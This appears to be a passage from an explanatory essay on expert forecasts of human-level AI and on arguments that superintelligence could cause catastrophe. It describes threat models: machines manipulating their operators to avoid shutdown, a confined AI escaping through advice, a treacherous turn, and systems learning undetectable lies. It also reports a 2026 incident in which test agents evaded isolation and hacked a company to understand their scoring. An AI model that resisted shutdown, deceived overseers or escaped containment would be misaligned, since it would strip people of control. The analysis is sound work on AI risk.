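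The most influential reaction to the early failures was a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, published by Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Lighthill found that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and he put much of the blame on the *combinatorial explosion*. Each extra step multiplies the possibilities a program has to consider, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one. He was also unimpressed by chess programs, the best of which played like a good amateur at an English county club. He defended his views in a BBC debate against three supporters of AI, including the American computer scientist John McCarthy. Public funding for AI in Britain then shrank, and research survived at only a few universities.

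Lighthill was largely right about the programs of his time, and the combinatorial explosion is a real obstacle. But his assessment was a poor guide to what later programs could do. AlphaGo had to handle far more possibilities than any chess program, and did so by learning which moves were worth examining.

Famous forecasts also distort our picture of what experts believed, because people remember the boldest ones. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results. About 70 per cent of the answers were fifty years or more, and hardly anyone chose ten years or less. Simon's forecast, which then had 13 years left, was far more optimistic than his colleagues' typical view.

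### Asking about superintelligence directly

In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

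| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
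| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on general AI, who had chosen to work on that goal, gave 42 per cent of the answers. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within 30 years was no more likely than not. Both groups thought superintelligence was unlikely within two years, so few of them expected an explosion that takes machines far past people almost at once.

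Respondents could also answer "never". Only 2 of the 170 said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 10 per cent, 7 said it would never reach 50, and 28 said it would never reach 90. However, about 30 people ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to such a machine. Most of them must have either skipped the next question or named a year by which the machine had a 50 per cent chance of existing. Perhaps they understood the box differently from how Müller and Bostrom meant it.

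The people most hostile to the idea that AI could become much smarter than humans may not have answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Dreyfus refused to take part, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got only three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply were more sceptical than those who did.

An earlier poll suggests it might have been. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of 123 people said machines would never simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning, and another 41 per cent said it would take over fifty years. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since someone who thinks a machine could do most jobs may still doubt that it could have every aspect of a human mind. The poll also predates the main successes of neural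 networks.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts runs the longest series of such surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. The question again assumes that science continues without major disruption, so the answers leave out the chance that a war delays the work.

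| Year of survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 figure comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and the latest from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060. The expected date therefore hardly changed for six years, then moved about twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the public release of ChatGPT. In this series, the expected arrival of human-level AI has come much closer, contrary to the common joke that it is always 25 years away.

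AI Impacts calculates these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises over time, and then averaging the curves. The dates are therefore not the typical researcher's best guess. If half the respondents gave a 90 per cent chance by 2042 and the other half gave 10 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, although nobody thought the chances were even.

AI Impacts published its survey in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, eight months before the release of GPT-5. Its forecast of 2042 is therefore weak evidence of what researchers expect now.

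### How much the dates are worth

The wording of the question has affected experts' forecasts more than anything that has happened in AI since 2016. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance of full automation of occupations by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for tasks. Both forecasts cannot be right, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too, but no individual had to contradict himself, since different people answered the two questions.

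Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the occupation question also requires companies to deploy the machines. As worded, the question covers only whether the machines could be built, though some respondents may have interpreted it more broadly. Another analyst pooled the two questions from the 2023 survey and got a date of 2073, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Sarma and colleagues add that even with a fixed definition, changing how a question is worded can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

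Few of the people invited to take the surveys reply, and the response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress, which makes it harder for people with strong views to select themselves into the sample, and AI Impacts pays respondents to attract those with no special interest in the topic. She also compared the people who replied in 2023 with those who did not, and found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A perfectly representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

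Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers see new models before anyone else, but they also have money and reputation at stake, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would improve the forecast.

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and nobody can practise predicting human-level AI the way weather forecasters practise predicting rain. The researchers' shorter-term forecasts offer a partial check on their accuracy. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but language models could do it roughly three years earlier. Simon, by contrast, expected progress too soon, so adding or subtracting a few years won't reliably correct today's forecasts. Grace herself sees little reason to think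 the survey's forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Panels and newer forecasts

To address the lack of a track record, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and compares their answers with the public's. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. The public expected even less than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. It will be possible to check within a few years which group was closer on such near-term forecasts.

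Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it will arrive, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, an even chance of arriving before 2060. The panel's overall probability of AGI by 2060 is then only 30 per cent.

Forecasters who extrapolate from recent trends expect much earlier dates than the surveyed researchers did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title says the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". These forecasts use newer evidence than the surveys, but they depend on trends measured over a few years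 continuing, and they can go wrong in the same way as Simon's.

### Opinion about whether it is possible

The surveys are more useful on whether experts think such machines are possible at all. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only four of them (3.9 per cent) thought nobody could build AGI, while 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. The poll is small, but it agrees with Müller and Bostrom's result from a very different period.

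Many of the same researchers doubt that present methods are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that about half said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6 per cent said the same of superintelligence. Their doubt is about the method and the date. Someone can believe a machine is possible without knowing how to build it, as most physicists do with commercial fusion plants that compete on price.

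This agreement is only modest evidence that superintelligence is possible. Most AI researchers have no special knowledge of evolution or the limits of physics, and those who have thought about the question have mostly met the same arguments as everyone else. Counting both their opinions and those arguments would partly count the same evidence twice. But their agreement makes it unlikely that the idea contains a technical mistake that any specialist would notice.

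People sometimes cite the *Statement on Superintelligence* as further evidence of expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) puts the total at over 133,000.

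The number of signatories does not measure what experts expect. Most of them are not AI researchers, and nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign. A signature also shows what someone wants, which can differ from what they expect. A person who gave superintelligence a 5 per cent chance this century could reasonably sign, and so could one who expected it next year.

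## How arguments for catastrophe use the premise

People who call for a ban on superintelligence think it would be dangerous, which does not follow from its being possible. Arguments that it could cause a catastrophe usually have four premises:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. People will build it.
3. Its goals may conflict with ours.
4. If they do, its greater ability will let it get its way.

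The conclusion is that people may permanently lose control of their future, or die out. Writers call this an *existential catastrophe*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have.

The first premise alone implies no danger. Governments could build a nuclear bomb twice as powerful as any they have tested, but it has hurt nobody because nobody has built it. If people do build a superintelligence, it might cure diseases. If its goals conflicted with people's, it would have a reason to act against them, but they could switch it off if it were no better than they are at planning and persuasion. The argument needs the last premise to rule that out.

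In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) coined the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of skipping the premise about goals. An example is concluding that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them, which assumes that it would want to. He pointed out that people make the same mistake when they argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could.

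### Turing and Good on losing control

At the end of his talk for *The '51 Society*, Turing went in a few sentences from machines that think to machines that take control. He asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In his Third Programme talk the same year, he had mentioned keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

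He did not explain why machines would want control or how they would get it. They might seize it, or people might hand it over because the machines made better decisions. Later writers developed both possibilities, which call for different precautions.

Good paid more attention to the machines' aims. In 1959 he wrote that an explosion of machine intelligence could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His famous 1965 remark was that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

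By 1970, when he wrote *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good wanted an association to study the dangers. Some people had suggested that operators should be ready to cut the machine's power. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good replied that this might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggesting well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later have those opponents imprisoned or executed.

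The early steps in this story are recommendations that a sensible manager might accept. The machine gains power because people have found its advice useful, and by the time they want to switch it off, nobody willing to do so is near the switch. The story still depends on the machine wanting to stay on and on nobody noticing the pattern. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians. But voters also have elections, courts and rival parties to keep politicians in check, and similar checks on machines might help even if nobody could tell what the machines wanted.

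### Vinge on confinement

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought another obvious precaution, locking the machine away and using only its answers, was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

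At that speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, so a master who took a minute to reply would keep the prisoner waiting for almost two years. The prisoner would have plenty of time to plan but few opportunities to learn how the masters react, so a plan that depended on subtle manipulation might fail. Vinge's example is more convincing as a warning about advice that the masters cannot check. There is no reason to build a machine unless people will act on its answers, and once they do, it is already affecting the world outside.

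Vinge also doubted that people could make a superintelligence safe by building rules into it. He expected that rules strict enough for safety would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He also used competition to argue that people will build superintelligence if they can. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he thought, that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

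The British writer Cade described a similar dilemma in 1966, according to lukeprog. A government that limits the information its machine receives gets worse advice, while one that sets no limits effectively hands control of the country to the machine. Cade expected that nations would have to either surrender control or be dominated by nations that already had.

Competitive pressure is strong, but people sometimes resist it. Carlsmith observes that people have largely refrained from cloning humans, and that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents. These examples count against Vinge's claim that AI progress is certain to continue, but they don't show that people would stop it. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to maintain than a ban on human cloning, because companies can make far more money from AI that does engineering work than from cloning people.

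### Why its goals might conflict with ours

Vinge's prisoner wants to be free because people generally do. A machine might not, so the argument needs another reason to expect conflict. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter discusses one in response to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky replied that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might also count a tiny molecular smiley face as a smile. While the machine was weak, the easiest way to get smiles would be to please people. If it became superintelligent, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces instead.

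In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose main goal was to make paperclips, and which turned the Earth into paperclip factories. He later generalised the point in two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). In one of them, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*, he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This contradicts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically discover what is right and do it.

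Carlsmith illustrates this with a form of chess in which the aim is to lose. A more intelligent program would be better at losing, but it would not conclude that it ought to win or reduce poverty instead.

The thesis is plausible, and it removes one reason for confidence that a superintelligence would be kind, but it gives no reason to expect that it would not be. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence *could* have stable, overriding final goals of any kind. This does not tell us which goals it is likely to have. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and a machine that learns from human writing might end up with fairly human goals.

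Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, supplies such a reason. Agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to collect stamps can both use more money. Similarly, a machine with almost any goal can do more to achieve it if it stays switched on and has more computing power. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) had already described drives to protect oneself and acquire resources. A machine with these drives could harm people without hating them, because they were in its way or owned something it could use.

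In his 2014 book, Bostrom combined these ideas to argue that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and have goals unrelated to human welfare. If so, it would have reasons to take resources that people need to live. He added that good behaviour in tests might not be reassuring, because a machine too weak to resist would have a reason to cooperate until it became strong enough. It might then suddenly stop cooperating, which he called a *treacherous turn*.

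A machine's ability can determine whether it tries to take control. Suppose that a machine achieves 1 unit of its goal by obeying people, 10 by taking control, and 0 if it tries to take control and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worth 10*p* on average, so it does better by trying whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. A machine with a 1 per cent chance would therefore obey, while one with the same goals and a 50 per cent chance would try.

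The numbers depend on the machine's goals as well as its ability. Extra power would be worth very little to a machine that only had to finish a report by Friday. If engineers had made the machine strongly averse to deceiving or harming people, taking control might be worth less than nothing to it. Carlsmith adds that a machine might not have goals in the relevant sense. Translating a document does not seem to require a plan for changing the world, and perhaps a collection of specialised programs could do most of the valuable work.

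### The case that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. Engineers train AI systems instead of programming their goals, so nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will pursue in new circumstances.

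Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people a liking for sweet food because sugar contained energy their ancestors needed. People then invented artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but have almost no calories. They argue that a machine trained to be helpful may similarly end up wanting something that went along with helpfulness in training, and that a superintelligence would find better ways to get that thing than helping people.

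The comparison with evolution explains how a trained system could end up with goals its makers never intended. It is weaker evidence that this will nearly always happen, because no one inspected or corrected humans as they evolved. Carlsmith makes a related point about the popular warning that superintelligence would leave us as powerless as chimpanzees are now. Chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, while people can control much about how they build AI.

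Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that nobody would survive to learn from a failure with a superintelligence. Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over, because those systems could not have taken control even if they had tried. This part of their case depends heavily on how smart the machine is. If AI stopped at about the level of a good engineer, people could probably make several serious mistakes and still recover.

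They compare the outcome to a game against a strong chess program, in which people can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and a superhuman program with only a king left will lose to any competent player who still has a queen. The comparison therefore works only if a superintelligence starts with enough resources or can get them before people react.

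### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith split an argument of this kind into six premises about what happens by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and his other figures stayed the same.

| Premise | His estimate | Total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
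| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Building such AI so that it does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building an attractive version that does | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
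| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying his estimates gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith thought there was about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Someone certain that the machines would be built, but who agreed with him about everything else, would put the chance at only about 8 per cent. Most of his doubt concerns whether the machines would seek power and whether people could stop them.

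His first premise also requires less than superintelligence. The machines have to beat the best people only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, and he says they need not reach human level at everything. Evidence that nobody can build a superintelligence would therefore not refute his argument, though it would make the fifth premise less likely.

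Ability therefore enters the argument twice. If the first premise were certain, and the machines turned out to be superintelligent and this raised the fifth estimate from 40 to 80 per cent, the total would be about 16 per cent instead of 8. An early arrival could also raise the third estimate, because Carlsmith was counting partly on fifty years of safety research.

He did not think large failures would inevitably become total ones. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from the end of human control. Smaller incidents would serve as *warning shots* and might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. But he doubted warnings would be enough, since people have known about climate change for decades without solving it. A superficial repair might also hide the problem. If engineers penalise a system whenever they catch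 it lying, it may learn to tell only lies they cannot detect.

Good had noticed a complication with the last premise. If machines replaced people and could not be conscious, their society might be complex and interesting, but no one would be there to experience it. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought was still better than a society where most people live in misery. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, especially if some systems deserve moral concern, but he wants to avoid people losing power before they have chosen to give it up.

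Carlsmith emphasised that his figures are very rough. His total ranged from about 1 per cent with more optimistic guesses to about 40 per cent with more pessimistic ones, so the calculation is more useful for finding which premises people disagree about than for measuring the risk. Splitting an argument into many premises can make its conclusion look too unlikely, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. He also knew that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which could have biased his estimate upwards. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

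### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Some arguments for catastrophe do not depend on AI becoming much smarter than people. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the main types of catastrophe to worry about differ at each level of AI ability. Several of them would still be possible if AI never passed the human level.

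**Many copies.** Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in competition. One advantage is that there could be many of them. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a data centre with 200,000 chips could run 200,000 human-level minds. If they worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as about a million employees.

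A million workers are not enough to take over the world. Walmart has about two million employees and does not control any country. The AI copies would need money, equipment and some protection from interference, and governments would have AI systems of their own. The danger grows if companies run hundreds of millions of copies and put them in charge of factories, banks and weapons. This argument does not require a smarter kind of mind, but it may still rely on the premise that AI can become much smarter than humans, because a group that large might count as a collective superintelligence.

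**Gradual loss of influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any machine attacking them. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need citizens to work and pay taxes. If AI became better and cheaper at nearly every job, companies that kept human workers would lose to companies that did not, and a government funded by taxes on AI firms would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

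If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of it fell from 60 to 6 per cent, workers as a group would earn as much as before but control a tenth as large a share of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and warn that it could look like prosperity. It would become *absolute* if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. On that account, social policy would have to address much of the risk, because no single system is at fault.

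People could resist by taxing AI profits or owning shares in the companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Oil-rich countries offer some evidence on each side. Many of their governments are not very accountable to citizens, whose taxes they don't need, but Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. The scenario seems possible but not inevitable.

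Gradual scenarios require AI that can outcompete people in almost every role, but not superintelligence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still essential to many jobs, their work would continue to give them influence.

The misuse argument does not require an AI with harmful goals, because the person using it already has them. The AI only has to make that person more capable, for example by finding a weakness in a power grid's software or helping to design a dangerous virus. Even an AI that is worse than a leading expert could be very useful to someone with no training. The argument depends on how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders, who can use the same systems to repair software or detect an outbreak.

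**Agents out of control.** AI systems that are not superintelligent have already caused harm that their makers did not intend. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

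If METR is right about the motive, this is modest evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents broke into a real company as a means to an ordinary end. The incident also fits Carlsmith's description of a warning shot, which includes AI systems escaping from contained environments and getting access to resources without permission. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to the agents and then moved to contain them. The incident shows that a large group of fairly capable agents can get past measures meant to isolate them, but it provides little evidence about whether people could contain much smarter agents.

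### Whether intelligence is power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that arguments for catastrophe confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Henrich, they attribute people's power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. They count AI among those tools, so they expect the people who use it to become more powerful as it improves. They think society should concentrate on preventing AI systems from acquiring power, for example by monitoring them and strictly limiting what each can access.

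Everyday examples support them. The most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, and being brilliant does not get a prisoner out of prison. Carlsmith accepts a version of this point, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also accepts that a power-seeking machine would face obstacles. New weapons take laboratories and time to develop, a large factory is hard to hide, and human opponents would have capable AI to help them.

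Defenders of the argument reply that intelligence is a way of getting power. A machine that invents valuable products can earn money, and one that understands people can persuade them to do physical work for it. Defenders add that people may hand over power without being tricked. In Good's story, the operators lose control by taking advice that seems sensible, and in Cade's, governments give up control because their rivals might do so first. Limits on access work only if people are willing to keep them when loosening them would be more profitable.

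Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet foolish enough to pursue paperclips regardless of the harm. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at simpler jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good reply to stories in which the machine misunderstands its orders, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to understand what people want and care about something else. Such a machine could do well at every simpler job because it understood what its testers were looking for.

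The claim that people with AI tools can keep up holds only if they can trust those tools. If the best systems were all unreliable in the same way, using more of them would not help, and people might not be able to check the systems' work themselves. If many systems were trustworthy, a single rogue one would face opponents nearly as capable as itself. The objection is therefore strongest when progress is gradual and many systems have similar abilities, and weakest if one system becomes far more capable than the rest.

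Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best human forecasters were still ahead in the 2025 results. The persuasion study of June 2026, in which AI systems raised more in donations than professional canvassers, comes closer to contradicting them. But donors may be glad they gave, so the study does not show that an AI could persuade its guards to release it.
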